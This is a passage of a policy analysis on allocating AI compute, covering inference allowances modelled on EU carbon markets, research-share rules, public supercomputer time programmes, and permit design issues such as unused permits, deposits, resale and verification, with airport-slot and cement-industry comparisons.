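A plant running just below half its historical level could double its allowances by producing slightly more. Branger and colleagues give the example of a plant that used to make 1 million tonnes a year of clinker, the material ground to make cement, and now needs only 400,000. If it makes another 100,000 tonnes, it gets an extra 2.9 million euros of allowances, at 8 euros each, and needs about 0.6 million euros of them to cover the additional emissions. It therefore gains as long as it loses less than about 2.3 million euros, or 23 euros a tonne, on the extra clinker.

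The researchers had data on 246 plants. Output in 2012 determined allowances for 2013, so they compared what the plants made in 2012 with an estimate of what they would have made without the thresholds. The difference was 6.4 million tonnes of clinker, or 5 per cent of the EU's output. Plants responded most strongly in countries where an economic crisis had reduced demand, especially Spain and Greece. Companies exported the extra clinker, moved production between plants, or put more clinker into their cement in place of cheaper materials. Company executives confirmed these practices in interviews for an earlier study. The estimate assumes that the allocation rule had no effect on how much cement people bought or what it cost.

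The thresholds reduced the number of free allowances by 6.4 million. Allocating allowances in direct proportion to output would have cut another 40 million, and no plant could have doubled its allocation by producing a little more. The disadvantage is that every plant would have received more allowances for each extra tonne it produced, including plants nowhere near a threshold.

Thresholds would be easier to exploit with compute, because a developer doesn't have to sell or store useless calculations. A developer might have permits for 100,000 chips, and be able to resell each permit for $10,000 a year, but only have work for 40,000 chips. If it would lose half of its permits for using fewer than 50,000 chips, it could run another 10,000 on pointless jobs. That might cost $10 million in electricity, but it would let the developer keep permits worth $500 million a year.

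### Allowances for AI inference

Bornstein and Bedi base their cap-and-trade proposal for AI (revised in May 2026) on carbon markets like Europe's. It would cover only inference, because they think a cap on all computing would be too harsh on research. Companies that use more than a certain amount of compute would get free allowances each year, measured in units of electrical power. They could use, sell or save these allowances. Bornstein and Bedi worry that companies would move abroad if they had to buy allowances from the government.

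Each company would receive

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of operations the company uses. The benchmark is the power an operation should need, judged by what efficient companies achieve. The assistance factor is normally 1, but officials could, for example, raise it for a company that uses clean energy or lower it for one that abuses a monopoly.

Bornstein and Bedi refer to a company's current output when they explain benchmarks, and for AI they give the EU's two-year rolling average as an example. Neither measure uses a fixed past date, so a company that does more inference gets more allowances, either at once or within a couple of years.

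This weakens their proof that the system reduces computing. In their model, a company that uses x operations suffers a loss of 1/x^k from imperfect performance, where k is a positive number, and pays a cost of a for each operation. Without a cap, it does best by using

x = (k/a)^(1/(k + 1))

Under their system, each operation also uses up an allowance that the company could have sold for b. This raises the company's cost per operation to a + b, so it uses fewer operations. But the proof assumes that the company's allocation is fixed, whereas under the formula it grows with use.

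Bornstein and Bedi don't work out what happens in that case, but their model can be extended to cover it. Let m be the number of operations that a company can cover with the allowances it earns from one extra operation. It equals the benchmark times the assistance factor, divided by the power the company itself needs per operation. The company's real cost per operation is now a + b(1 − m), so it uses

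x = (k/(a + b(1 − m)))^(1/(k + 1))

Setting k to 1 and both a and b to 0.01 gives the following results, in arbitrary units.

| Situation | m | Operations used |
|---|---|---|
| No system | – | 10 |
| Fixed allocation, as in the proof | 0 | 7.1 |
| Updated, company needs more power than the benchmark | 0.9 | 9.5 |
| Updated, company matches the benchmark | 1 | 10 |
| Updated, company needs less power than the benchmark | 1.2 | 11.2 |

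The system has no effect on use by a company that matches the benchmark. A more efficient company computes more than it would without the system, because each operation earns more allowances than it uses. The table assumes that the extra allowances arrive immediately. With a two-year average and 10 per cent interest, the company that matches the benchmark would use about 9.4 units, still much closer to 10 than to 7.1.

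The system might not cap the total, either. The formula sets each company's allowances separately, so if every company doubled its inference, the total number of allowances would double too. Europe prevents this by multiplying each factory's allocation by a common correction factor, which was 0.9427 in 2013. Bornstein and Bedi's formula has no such factor. Adding one would limit total use, but companies would then compete for shares by doing more inference, which would push up the price of allowances.

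Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, and they say this would reduce the number of operations. A lower benchmark would reduce electricity use, but not necessarily operations. If the benchmark and a company's electricity use per operation both halve, the company gets half as many allowances but also needs half as many per operation, so it can do as much computing as before.

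Measuring output in operations also differs from the practice in carbon markets, where a steel company earns allowances for the steel it makes rather than the energy it uses. Under this proposal, an AI company would earn more allowances by answering the same question with a bigger model. Counting answers, or the amount of text in them, would avoid that problem, although counting text might lead companies to make their answers longer.

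The proof would hold if officials based allocations on inference in a past year. However, a company that moved abroad could then keep its free allowances and sell them, unless officials took them away. The main argument for updating is that an allocation based on current activity gives companies a reason to keep that activity in the country. Some economists therefore prefer output-based allowances for industries such as cement that face foreign competition.

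### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

A rule can reward capacity even if the government issues no permits. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed that frontier companies devote at least 70 per cent of their compute to outside customers and, eventually, at least 25 per cent to published safety research. Each company would then have at most 5 per cent for making AI more capable, including training, experiments and running AI systems that do research, so a company with more compute could do more of this work.

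A company with 1 million chips could then use 50,000 of them to improve its AI. To use one more, it would have to own another 20, of which 14 would serve customers and 5 would do safety research. The AI Futures Project doesn't discuss this effect, but it follows from the percentages. The effect would be weaker in the early stages, when the safety minimum might be only 5 per cent. The company could then use a quarter of its chips to improve its AI, so it would have to own only four more to add one to that work.

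Whether a company would buy the 20 chips depends largely on its customers. The chips cost $600,000 at $30,000 each. If the chips that serve customers only break even, they bring in $420,000, and the safety chips earn nothing. The company would then buy all 20 only if the additional research chip did work worth more than $180,000. If customers paid more, as many did in 2026, the company might want most of those chips anyway. A company with too few customers could sell inference below cost, or even give it away, to be allowed more research.

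A company could also grow by buying a competitor. Suppose the company with 1 million chips buys a firm that has 200,000, all serving customers. It now has 1.2 million chips and may use 60,000 of them to improve its AI, although nobody has built a new chip. The rule could therefore encourage mergers as well as building.

The AI Futures Project wants officials to measure AI capabilities and adjust the percentages as they learn more. That could make companies compete to install more chips. Suppose two companies have 1 million chips each and use the permitted 5 per cent to improve their AI, or 100,000 chips in total. If one company doubles its chips to 2 million, officials would have to cut the share to about 3.3 per cent to keep the total at 100,000. The larger company could then use about 67,000 chips for this work and the other only about 33,000. Officials would in effect be dividing a fixed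 amount of research compute in proportion to installed chips.

An absolute limit would remove this incentive. If each company could use at most 50,000 chips to improve its AI, buying more chips for customers wouldn't raise its limit. But the same limit would hardly affect a company that had only 60,000 chips, and companies might split up to get several limits. Officials who wanted different limits for different companies would have to decide who got what. They could set each company's limit at 5 per cent of the chips it owned on a past date, but this would still disadvantage newcomers.

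The AI Futures Project lists absolute limits as an option but doesn't say why it prefers shares. It argues that its proposal as a whole would let companies keep earning money from customers, let auditors check how companies used their compute, and make it hard for the government to use the rule against a single company. Setting the same absolute limit for every company would have these advantages too. Shares do more to ensure that companies spend compute on safety research, though officials could combine a minimum for safety research with an absolute limit on other research.

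A rule that lasted only a short time would probably give companies little incentive to build more capacity. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up in about a year if American companies stopped, so it expects that the United States could slow down alone for at most a year or so. Chips were so scarce in 2026 that few companies could have ordered and installed many extra ones in that time. An international agreement could last for years or even decades, which would give companies much more time to build.

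## Sharing out time on publicly owned computers

Officials already choose among applicants for AI compute when they allocate time on machines that governments own or rent. Unlike a training-run permit, an award of machine time includes the use of a machine, so applicants don't have to buy chips to qualify. These awards still show how officials compare applications and how applicants respond.

| Programme | Machines | Who may apply | How it chooses | Size and length of awards |
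|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE, United States (2026) | Up to 60% of the time on Frontier and Aurora, which have about 38,000 and 64,000 GPUs | Researchers and companies from any country | Peer review and a technical check | Usually 500,000 to 2 million node-hours per machine; one to three years |
| National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, United States (2025) | Equivalent to about 5,000 H100s | American researchers, teachers, students, nonprofits and small businesses | Review of proposals | Varies |
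| EuroHPC AI Factories, Europe (2026) | About 25,000 AI processors in each of the largest | Companies, researchers and public bodies in eligible countries | A queue for small requests, expert review for large ones | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours for three months, or more for up to a year |
| AI Research Resource, Britain (2025) | About 6,500 GPUs | British researchers and companies | Calls for proposals | Varies by call |
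| IndiaAI (2025) | Over 38,000 GPUs belonging to private companies | Startups, researchers, students and public bodies | Officials approve projects, and users pay a reduced price | One startup reportedly got 4,096 H100s for six months |
| National model project, South Korea (2025) | About 500 GPUs per team at first, 1,000 or more later | Teams led by Korean companies | A contest with eliminations | About six months at a time |

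(GPUs are the usual AI chips. A node-hour is an hour on one of a supercomputer's servers, each of which has four GPUs on Frontier.)

The US NAIRR pilot combines time on government supercomputers with cloud credits and other help from companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) calculates the pilot's size and considers it too small for the country's researchers. India mostly subsidises time on private machines, which *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) calls market-based provision. The paper warns that this approach may simply subsidise established cloud companies.

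### One application through peer review

INCITE, a US Department of Energy programme, awards 60 per cent of the time on supercomputers at the Oak Ridge and Argonne national laboratories. Another 30 per cent goes to a programme tied more closely to the department's mission, and the laboratories' directors hand out the last 10 per cent, according to INCITE (2025).

Suppose a university team wants 1 million node-hours on Frontier in 2027 to train a model that predicts how new materials behave. It should start preparing months before the 15 June 2026 deadline, because reviewers expect evidence that its software runs well on thousands of GPUs. A team without access to a machine that large can ask the directors for start-up time at any time of year, though Bykov (2025), in *OLCF User Meeting*, advises asking at least two months before applications close.

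The team then writes a proposal of up to 15 pages. INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* suggest about four pages on why the research matters, six on its goals and five on the computing. A separate table lists the node-hours each stage of the work needs. The team can't include letters of support.

Next, a panel of scientists judges the research, the method, the team and whether the amount of time requested is reasonable. Staff at the computing centre separately check that the software is ready and suits the machine. A committee of the centres' managers makes the final choice, giving the most weight to the research's potential impact. It may grant less time than the team asked for, and it can use the table of stages to see what a smaller award would still achieve. The team would expect an answer in November. If it wins a three-year award, it has to submit a renewal request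 each year and show that it has met its goals.

In the 2025 round, INCITE accepted 45 of 110 new proposals, or 41 per cent, and all 36 renewals. Teams asked for 86 million node-hours on Frontier and got about 38 million. Bykov reports that 92 per cent of proposals were meritorious, so the programme turned away roughly 50 that it considered good enough. The American officials who awarded radio licences by hearings also had difficulty choosing between strong applicants. For 2026, OLCF (2026) reported 75 awards from 143 proposals, new and renewed. The awards include 1 million node-hours on Aurora for AI models of materials and about 1.2 million on Frontier for a study of HIV.

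The renewing teams had already won awards for more than one year, so the renewal figures don't show favouritism towards past winners. Once the approved term ends, INCITE's *Proposal Renewal Instructions* require a new proposal. INCITE also reserves 10 per cent of its time for researchers within ten years of their doctorates who haven't led an INCITE project before.

The review should catch crude exaggeration, since a team must tie its request to specific computing jobs and show how fast its software runs. But INCITE may consider a request too small if it is below a fifth of the average award. The average on Frontier in 2025 was about 696,000 node-hours, so that minimum would be roughly 139,000. A team that could answer its question with 100,000 has some reason to plan a larger study. INCITE discourages small requests because it wants work that only a huge machine can do, and it sends smaller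 projects elsewhere. A permit scheme with a similar minimum would discourage efficient training.

### What happens to unused time

At Argonne, a team that falls behind can lose part of its award during the year. ALCF's *Pullback Policy* limits how much staff can cut on each of two dates.

| Date | Share of the award used so far | Most that staff may remove from the unused part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | Under 10% | 30% |
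| 1 May | 10% to just under 15% | 15% |
| 1 September | Under 10% | 75% |
| 1 September | 10% to just under 33% | 50% |
| 1 September | 33% to just under 50% | 33% |

This gives teams a reason to use their time promptly, but thresholds can also reward waste, as they did in the European cement industry. Suppose a team with 1 million node-hours has used 320,000 by the end of August and could lose half of the remaining 680,000, or 340,000. If it quickly runs another 10,000 node-hours of pointless jobs, it reaches 33 per cent and can lose only about 221,000, which is about 119,000 less.

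In practice, staff decide each case after talking to the team, so a team with a good reason for a delay may keep all its time, and a team may not benefit from running pointless jobs. The department's other large programme applies fixed percentages. Under the DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*, a project that has used less than a quarter of its time by 1 March 2027 loses half of what is left, though its leader can ask for an exemption.

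Officials could copy these reviews for training-run permits, but they would need to allow for developers using compute unevenly over the year. A developer may spend eight months testing methods on a small scale and then use nearly all of its compute in the last four. Cutting its permit in September could make the main run impossible.

### Europe's queues

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU body that runs supercomputers with its member countries, offers companies three ways to get time at its AI Factories, which are public computing centres with support staff. The smallest, Playground, is for beginners, and officials check applications within two working days. The second, described in EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*, offers up to 50,000 GPU-hours for one to three months, with approval in four working days. Both are first come, first served. Companies that need more must apply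 for Large Scale access, and a panel of experts chooses among them under EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025). That policy reserves up to 30 per cent of EuroHPC's share of computing time for industrial users and up to 25 per cent for scientific AI projects.

A queue is easy to run, and most of these awards are too small to justify a long review. Fifty thousand GPU-hours would keep about 23 GPUs busy for three months. But the 50,000-hour limit gives a company that needs 60,000 a reason to apply for slightly less than it needs, or to split its work between two applications.

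In its 2024 call for scientific projects, EuroHPC had reviewers score proposals from 0 to 5 on three criteria. It then gave computer time to proposals that scored at least 3 on each criterion and 10 in total, in order of arrival, until the time ran out (EuroHPC JU, 2024). Once a proposal was good enough to pass, improving it further made no difference, but submitting it earlier could help a lot. This method suits a programme with enough time for most good projects. If there were only four permits for frontier runs, it would give them to the first four qualifying applicants, even if later proposals were better.

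Research projects that already have EU funding skip the review and get priority, as do companies that have won certain awards from the European Innovation Council. This avoids judging the same project twice, but it makes the earlier award more valuable, and its judges may have paid little attention to how much compute the project needed.

By March 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026), Europe had selected 19 AI Factories, and awards of computer time for scientific AI projects lasted 12 months, up from 6 the year before. A longer award suits a project that has to collect data or fix its software along the way, but if the project fails, its computer time takes longer to reach someone else.

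### South Korea's eliminations

South Korea uses repeated tests instead of one long review to decide which AI teams to keep supporting. In 2025, its science ministry invited companies to build national AI models that didn't depend on foreign ones. Fifteen teams applied, and the ministry cut them to ten and then, in August, to five, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and Upstage. It planned to test the remaining teams about every six months and stop supporting the weakest until two were left.

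Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest search company, got through the first two cuts and had a working model by the first test in January 2026. Standard tests of ability counted for 40 points, expert judgement for 35 and users' opinions for 25. Naver Cloud scored among the top four, but its model used an image-processing component from Alibaba, and the ministry ruled that this did not meet the requirement to build the model independently. It dropped Naver Cloud along with NC AI, which had the lowest score. That left one team fewer than planned, so the ministry held another contest, and a startup called Motif Technologies won the open place in February.

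Testing finished models has a clear advantage over reading 15-page proposals, because a team has to produce a model within months to keep its GPUs and can't just promise results. The government also loses at most one stage's worth of compute on a team that fails. But a team that knows the test is coming may train for it, and a six-month deadline discourages research that might produce results only after two years.

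Naver Cloud's case also shows that a condition can matter more than the score. Requiring independence raises the compute each team needs, because training a component from scratch takes more compute than borrowing one. A government trying to reduce training would not want that effect, but the requirement made sense for one that wanted its own industry to learn the whole process.

### What a team gains by having its own machines

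Owning computers helps an INCITE applicant very little. Applicants can get free start-up time to test their software, and a team with a very large computer would find it harder to argue that it needed Frontier, since reviewers ask whether the work could be done elsewhere. INCITE therefore tests readiness without making applicants buy anything. A permit scheme could do something similar by lending small amounts of compute to developers that want to show they could manage a larger run.

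Extra machines help more in South Korea's contest because they can improve the model that the judges test. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud owned GPUs and rented some to the government for the project. At first they competed without government GPUs, while the other three teams received them. The result doesn't show that owning machines was decisive, because LG AI Research and Upstage both passed with government GPUs and Naver Cloud failed for another reason.

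Renting extra GPUs just to survive a test would make sense only if a team expected to gain a lot from winning. Suppose the next stage provides 1,000 GPUs for six months, worth about $13 million at $3 an hour. Renting 500 extra GPUs now would cost about $6.6 million. If they raised the team's chance of surviving from 60 to 80 per cent, survival would need to be worth about $33 million to justify the cost. The free compute covers only $13 million of that, but a company might value the title of national champion, or the government contracts that could follow, at more than the other $20 million.

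### How these awards compare with a frontier run

Even large public awards of computer time are small compared with frontier AI training runs. The table below compares several awards with a run of 10^26 FLOP, the size used in earlier examples, which the largest runs had passed by 2025. The calculations use the speed of the chip in the first example for every computer except Frontier, and assume that all chips run at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

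| Award | Compute, in FLOP | Awards needed for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Lane, 50,000 GPU-hours | 7 × 10^22 | About 1,400 |
| Average INCITE award on Frontier in 2025 | 1.5 × 10^24 | About 65 |
| 1,000 GPUs for six months, as in South Korea | 6 × 10^24 | About 16 |
| 4,096 GPUs for six months, as in India | 2.6 × 10^25 | About 4 |

South Korea's newer GPUs may do roughly twice as much computation as this suggests. INCITE awarded time on Frontier to 55 projects for 2025, and all of that time together would come to about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still not enough for the training run.

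A whole AI Factory with 25,000 processors could finish it in about four months if nobody else used the machine. But these centres exist to serve many users, and the Council of the European Union (2025) expects them to develop mainly mid-sized models. The Council thinks the next frontier models will need facilities at least three to four times as large.

The difference in size also affects how much applicants would spend to win and how easily impartial reviewers can be found. Bykov values an average INCITE award at several million dollars, so a 41 per cent chance of winning one justifies a few weeks of writing. In the earlier example, a permit for 250,000 chips was worth $15 billion after paying for the chips. A developer could reasonably spend hundreds of millions of dollars on consultants and lobbyists to raise its chance by a few percentage points. INCITE can also find reviewers easily,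 since it drew 108 from around the world in 2025 and most scientists have no stake in a given project. Far fewer people understand frontier training, and many of them work for, or own shares in, the companies that would apply.

The practical methods should transfer better than the peer review. For an award of any size, officials can ask for test results from a small run, tie a request to particular stages of work, and take back unused compute.

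### Does public time replace private purchases?

If a startup gets 100 public GPUs and cancels an order for 100 private ones, the public programme has changed who pays but not how much compute the startup uses. If the startup would not have bought any GPUs, its research gains 100. It might also buy its own later if its experiments work and it needs them to serve customers.

The most common of these probably varies between programmes. Universities and government laboratories made up about 85 per cent of INCITE's 2025 winners, and few of them could have spent several million dollars on a single project. But some winners are companies, such as Type One Energy, a fusion company that received 1.1 million node-hours on Frontier for 2026 and might otherwise have paid for some of that computing. INCITE charges the full cost to users who want to keep their results private, which limits companies'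 use of it as a free substitute for their own machines.

Fast Lane seems more likely to replace computing time that companies would have bought anyway. Fifty thousand GPU-hours would cost about $150,000 at $3 an hour, which a startup with investors could often afford. According to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*, small AI companies get the time free while larger ones pay for what they use. This directs the subsidy towards companies less able to buy time, though some of them could have bought it. Companies may also prefer to pay for a more convenient service. The interface policy brief *The European Union's AI Factories* suggests that limited engagement with the private sector could reduce the factories' effect on innovation, and that Europe's planned larger centres need to offer businesses more flexibility.

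In a chip shortage, government purchases leave fewer chips for private buyers. If manufacturers can supply only 100,000 chips this year and a government buys 10,000 for researchers, private buyers get 90,000, even if the researchers would have bought none themselves. The programme changes who has the chips but can't add to the total until manufacturers expand production.

Europe's next step could directly encourage private construction of computing centres. EuroHPC plans several AI "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 processors and costing 4 to 5 billion euros. Groups of companies and other partners will build and run them. EuroHPC and several countries will jointly buy computing time there, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call* (2026). EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*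 (2026) was still open in early December.

A government promise to buy computing time can make a project worth building. Suppose a group is sure of private customers for only 60,000 processors and would build a centre of that size without public support. If governments agree to pay for another 40,000, it can build a centre with 100,000. But if private customers would have taken all 100,000, the public contract doesn't make the centre any larger and pushes some of those customers elsewhere. Under a cap, governments that buy time based on a forecast of demand could also end up paying for processors that nobody has permission to use for training.

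An evaluation of EuroHPC judged it "particularly effective" at building infrastructure and giving European users access, as a paper from the Council of the European Union reports. That is a finding about access, and it would be true whether the users had been about to buy their own compute or not. (EuroHPC had awarded about 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects by October 2025, according to Wood (2025), in *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*, but a count of projects has the same limitation.)

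Officials could track rejected applicants to measure how much the awards replace compute that teams would have bought anyway. INCITE rejects dozens of good proposals each year, and those that just missed an award should resemble those that just won one. If the rejected teams soon rented similar amounts of compute elsewhere, the awards were mostly replacing purchases. If they dropped their projects or made them much smaller, the awards were supporting work that would not otherwise have happened. EuroHPC could similarly compare companies that applied shortly before a machine filled up with those that applied shortly afterwards.

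## Setting the permit's terms and watching for overbuilding

After choosing the winners, officials must decide how long a permit lasts, what happens if the holder doesn't use it, and whether the holder may sell it or save it for later. A condition that stops one abuse often makes another easier. The best practical evidence comes from airport slots, which are rights to land or take off at a busy airport at a set time. The compute examples use invented numbers.

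### How long a permit lasts

A short permit stops a developer from holding it unused for years, but it favours developers that already have chips. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that an American data centre takes about 24 months to get from project approval to running chips. A developer that started building only after winning a one-year permit would have no chips running before the permit expired. Developers would therefore build before knowing whether they would win a permit.

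Officials could instead start the year when the developer's chips start running. A slow developer could then hold its place under the cap indefinitely, so the permit would also need a deadline for starting.

Permits also need a rule for unfinished runs. If a permit is due to expire when a run is only nine-tenths complete, the developer may buy extra chips to finish in time. Officials can prevent this by letting the run continue until it has used the amount of compute stated in the permit.

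### Taking back unused permits

An airline in the EU must use at least 80 per cent of a series of slots or risk losing its claim to them, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of measures for temporary relief from the slot utilisation rules*. This rule makes it harder for an airline to shut out rivals by holding slots it doesn't need, but the airline may fly nearly empty planes to keep its slots.

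The EU suspended the rule in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The Commission later proposed restoring it with a 40 per cent threshold (Soone 2022, *'Ghost flights'*), and the EU settled on 50 per cent from March 2021. That winter, Lufthansa cut 33,000 flights but said it needed to operate another 18,000 to keep its slots. A spokesperson said in DW's *EU airlines seek relief to avoid 'ghost flights'* that these flights were open to passengers and had weak demand, but were not empty.

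Lufthansa had a reason to make the problem sound serious, because the Commission was proposing to raise the threshold to 64 per cent for the following summer (Fortune, 2022). A Commission official told RTÉ that no airline had provided evidence of empty flights. European air traffic was at 73 to 78 per cent of its 2019 level, so an average airline could easily have met a 50 per cent threshold, though one with many weak routes might not have. CNN reports that Greenpeace estimated a figure for all of Europe by scaling up Lufthansa's 18,000 flights, using the company's 17 per cent market share. That method gives about 106,000 flights, but it assumes that every other airline had the same problem.

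British figures also cast doubt on how much the rule matters. About 15,000 near-empty flights left the country between March 2020 and September 2021, according to a later Fortune article (2022), but the rule was not in force then. When it returned in October 2021 with a 50 per cent threshold, the monthly number of such flights didn't change, so airlines must have had other reasons for most of them.

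In 2026, a possible fuel shortage led the British government to let airlines hand back some summer slots without losing them permanently. This was partly to save fuel that near-empty aircraft would waste, according to CAPA's *UK DfT confirms contingency plans to reduce potential cancellations in summer 2026* (2026). Airlines could hand back 5 per cent of their slots, and later another 5 per cent. ACL's *Utilisation of the UK Governments alleviation related to fuel Situation (NS26)* (2026) records that they returned 5,276 of 970,278 slots under the first allowance and 2,288 under the second, less than 1 per cent in total. They could already leave 20 per cent of their slots unused, as City AM's *Heathrow, Gatwick revolt over Labour flight cancellation plans* reports. The 80 per cent rule therefore probably wasn't forcing many unwanted flights that summer.

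Officials also have to decide which excuses to accept. European guidance in 2026 excused airlines for cancelling flights because of a documented fuel shortage, but not because of higher fuel prices, according to Travel Extra's *Europe’s airports welcome Commission guidance on airport slot rules*. A compute scheme could similarly excuse a power failure but not a fall in the value of training.

Generous excuses for not using an allocation can protect established companies. View from the Wing's *FAA Lets Airlines Keep New York Airport Slots Without Flying*, a critical blog post, reports that American regulators will let airlines temporarily return up to 10 per cent of their slots at two New York airports until October 2027 without losing them. The regulators cited a shortage of air traffic controllers. No other airline can use the returned slots in the meantime.

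### When a pointless training job pays

A training job is easier to fake than a flight, since it needs no crew or passengers. A developer might have a permit for 10^26 FLOP a year, which officials will renew for free if the developer uses at least 80 per cent of it. If the developer has used only 60 per cent by the end of October and has no more useful training to do, it may run useless jobs to reach 80 per cent, because next year's permit is worth $50 million.

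To keep the permit, the developer must use another 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At the speed in the earlier examples, that takes about 13.9 million chip-hours, or roughly 9,500 chips running for two months. The developer could use this compute to retrain an old model with minor changes and get results worth perhaps $1 million.

If the chips would otherwise stand idle, the job costs the developer about $1.4 million in electricity, at $0.10 per chip-hour. The developer loses $0.4 million on the job and keeps a $50 million permit. If it could instead rent out the chips for $3 per chip-hour, doing the job would mean losing $42 million in rental income, but the developer would still come out ahead. It would give up the permit only if the rental price rose above about $3.70.

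Officials could reduce the waste by taking back only the unused percentage. Each extra 1 per cent of use would then save a developer $0.5 million of next year's permit. A developer with paying customers would lose $2.1 million in rent to gain that 1 per cent, so it wouldn't run the job. A developer that had overbuilt still would, because running the job on idle chips would cost only about $70,000 in electricity.

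A better remedy is to let developers return permits early without penalty, while another developer still has time to use them. Officials should also consider whether they want every permit used. If the government imposed the cap to reduce training, an unused permit serves that purpose, whereas an empty runway slot is a waste. Officials could then let unused permits expire without making next year's award depend on use.

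### Deposits

A deposit discourages developers from collecting permits they probably won't need. Suppose permits are free, and a developer thinks it has a 20 per cent chance of needing one, in which case the permit will be worth $50 million. Applying is worth $10 million on average. If the developer forfeits a deposit when it doesn't use the permit, a deposit above $12.5 million makes applying unprofitable. A developer that is 90 per cent sure of needing the permit will still apply with a deposit of about that size.

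However, a developer with idle chips could use up the whole permit for about $7 million of electricity, which is less than the deposit. Officials should therefore refund the deposit to developers that return permits early as well as to those that use them, though the refund could shrink as the year goes on. Even a refundable deposit ties up money, which is harder on a small company than a rich one. The security deposits that Texas may require from data-centre developers have the same drawback.

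Bornstein and Bedi suggest deposits for other purposes. A company could pay a deposit in proportion to the energy it expected to use in training, and get part of it back if the model proved efficient. It could also get a deposit back with interest after a set period if its model had caused no safety problems. They cite the success of bottle deposits in Michigan, where people returned 95 per cent of bottles after a year. But a safety deposit would give developers a reason to hide accidents, which they may be able to do, whereas a shop can see whether a customer has returned a bottle.

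### Resale

A developer that can sell a permit it doesn't need has less reason to hoard it or run pointless jobs. Resale also corrects some mistakes in the original allocation. But it attracts applicants who only want to sell, and it could let a developer that officials would have rejected buy permits.

The United States bans the sale of slots at New York's LaGuardia Airport, though airlines may lease or trade them temporarily. Spirit Airlines held 22 of these slots when it stopped flying in May 2026. The Federal Aviation Administration excused Spirit from the rule against leaving slots unused so that the airline could look for a buyer, according to the agency's *Petition for Exemption of the Terms of the Order Limiting Scheduled Operations* (2026). JetBlue won the slots in a bankruptcy auction, and in October the agency exempted the sale from the ban. By then Spirit had left the slots unused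 for five months, which would be almost half the term of an annual training permit.

JetBlue may not lease or trade the slots until after April 2028. A similar waiting period would discourage people from applying for permits just to resell them, but it would amount to a ban on resale if permits lasted only one year.

A resale tax can block useful sales if it applies to the whole price, though officials might prefer one, particularly if they gave the permits away. If a permit is worth $40 million to its holder and $50 million to another developer, a 50 per cent tax would leave the holder with at most $25 million from a sale, so the holder keeps the permit. Charging applicants more at the start would recover the money without discouraging later sales. Whatever the tax, officials should check that the buyer meets the same safety conditions as the original holder.

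### Saving permits for later

If developers can save unused permits for the next year, they have no reason to use them up in December. Bornstein and Bedi propose letting companies save their AI inference allowances, but their mathematical model covers only one year, so it doesn't show what effect saving would have.

Letting developers save training permits for later years can encourage overbuilding. A developer with permits for 10^26 FLOP a year needs about 8,000 chips to use them steadily. If it saves one year's permits and uses two years' worth in the next, it needs about 16,000. It can also do a training run twice as large as its annual limit. If many developers save permits and then use them in the same year, the country's total training compute could go far above that year's cap.

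Better algorithms also make a saved permit more powerful. To cancel that gain, officials would have to cut the value of saved permits by about 60 per cent a year, the same rate as for the cap, and few developers would save permits on those terms. As a compromise, officials could, for example, let developers carry over 10 per cent of their permits for one year at full value. That would let a delayed run finish without allowing large stockpiles.

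### Limits on holdings

Limits on the share of permits a developer can win at auction don't last if the winners can trade afterwards. A limit on holdings has to apply all year and include permits that a developer has bought, leased or saved. Such a limit gives a rich developer a reason to spread its permits among subsidiaries.

The effect of a cap on each company's share depends on whether related companies are counted together. At Luton Airport, near London, ACL lists Wizz Air's operations under three companies. The largest has about 20 per cent of the airport's 72,721 slots, and the three together have about 38 per cent. Wizz Air would therefore exceed a hypothetical 25 per cent limit only if its companies were counted as one.

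AI developers' ties to other companies can be harder to classify. A cloud company might own part of a developer, rent it chips and also train models itself. If officials counted the two as one company, they might block an ordinary commercial partnership, but counting them separately could let the cloud company control more permits than the limit is meant to allow.

### Promising future caps

Promising caps several years ahead discourages stockpiling but makes the cap harder to tighten. Officials could ease that problem by announcing a rule for lowering the cap, such as cutting it by 50 to 65 per cent a year, depending on measured progress.

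Developers also have to believe the promise to keep a cap. The FAA has extended its 2006 LaGuardia order ten times, so airlines with slots there have good reason to expect another extension, whatever the order's expiry date. AI developers could have equally good reason to doubt that a cap will last. The AI Futures Project, for example, would relax limits on American companies if China sped up. Under that policy, developers would find a five-year promise hard to believe and might stockpile chips anyway.

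### What officials can check

Officials can enforce a permit only if they can measure what it covers. The easiest thing to measure is the number of chips, which inspectors can check against sales records. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that could report their own location, limit how many other chips they connect to, or stop working without a valid licence. But it says these features need more research, especially on how to prevent tampering and keep owners' data private. Changes to chips also take a long time to reach the market.

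If a permit limits computing, officials need to know how long the chips run and at what share of their top speed. The 100-day job in the first example used 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP with its chips at 40 per cent of their top speed. At 30 per cent it would have used 2.6 × 10^25, and at 50 per cent 4.3 × 10^25. An official who knows only the number of chips and days could be wrong by a quarter in either direction. Issuing permits in chip-hours avoids this calculation, but it rewards developers for getting more computing out of each hour.

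Auditors inside a company can see its records of individual jobs. According to the AI Futures Project, METR has already had employee-like access to Anthropic's systems. The project thinks auditors and the threat of government penalties would be enough within one country. It expects an international agreement to need sturdier hardware, such as devices that monitor a data centre's network, because a government could do more than a company to deceive inspectors. Auditors may still struggle to judge why a company did a piece of research, and they can't see chips it secretly rents abroad.

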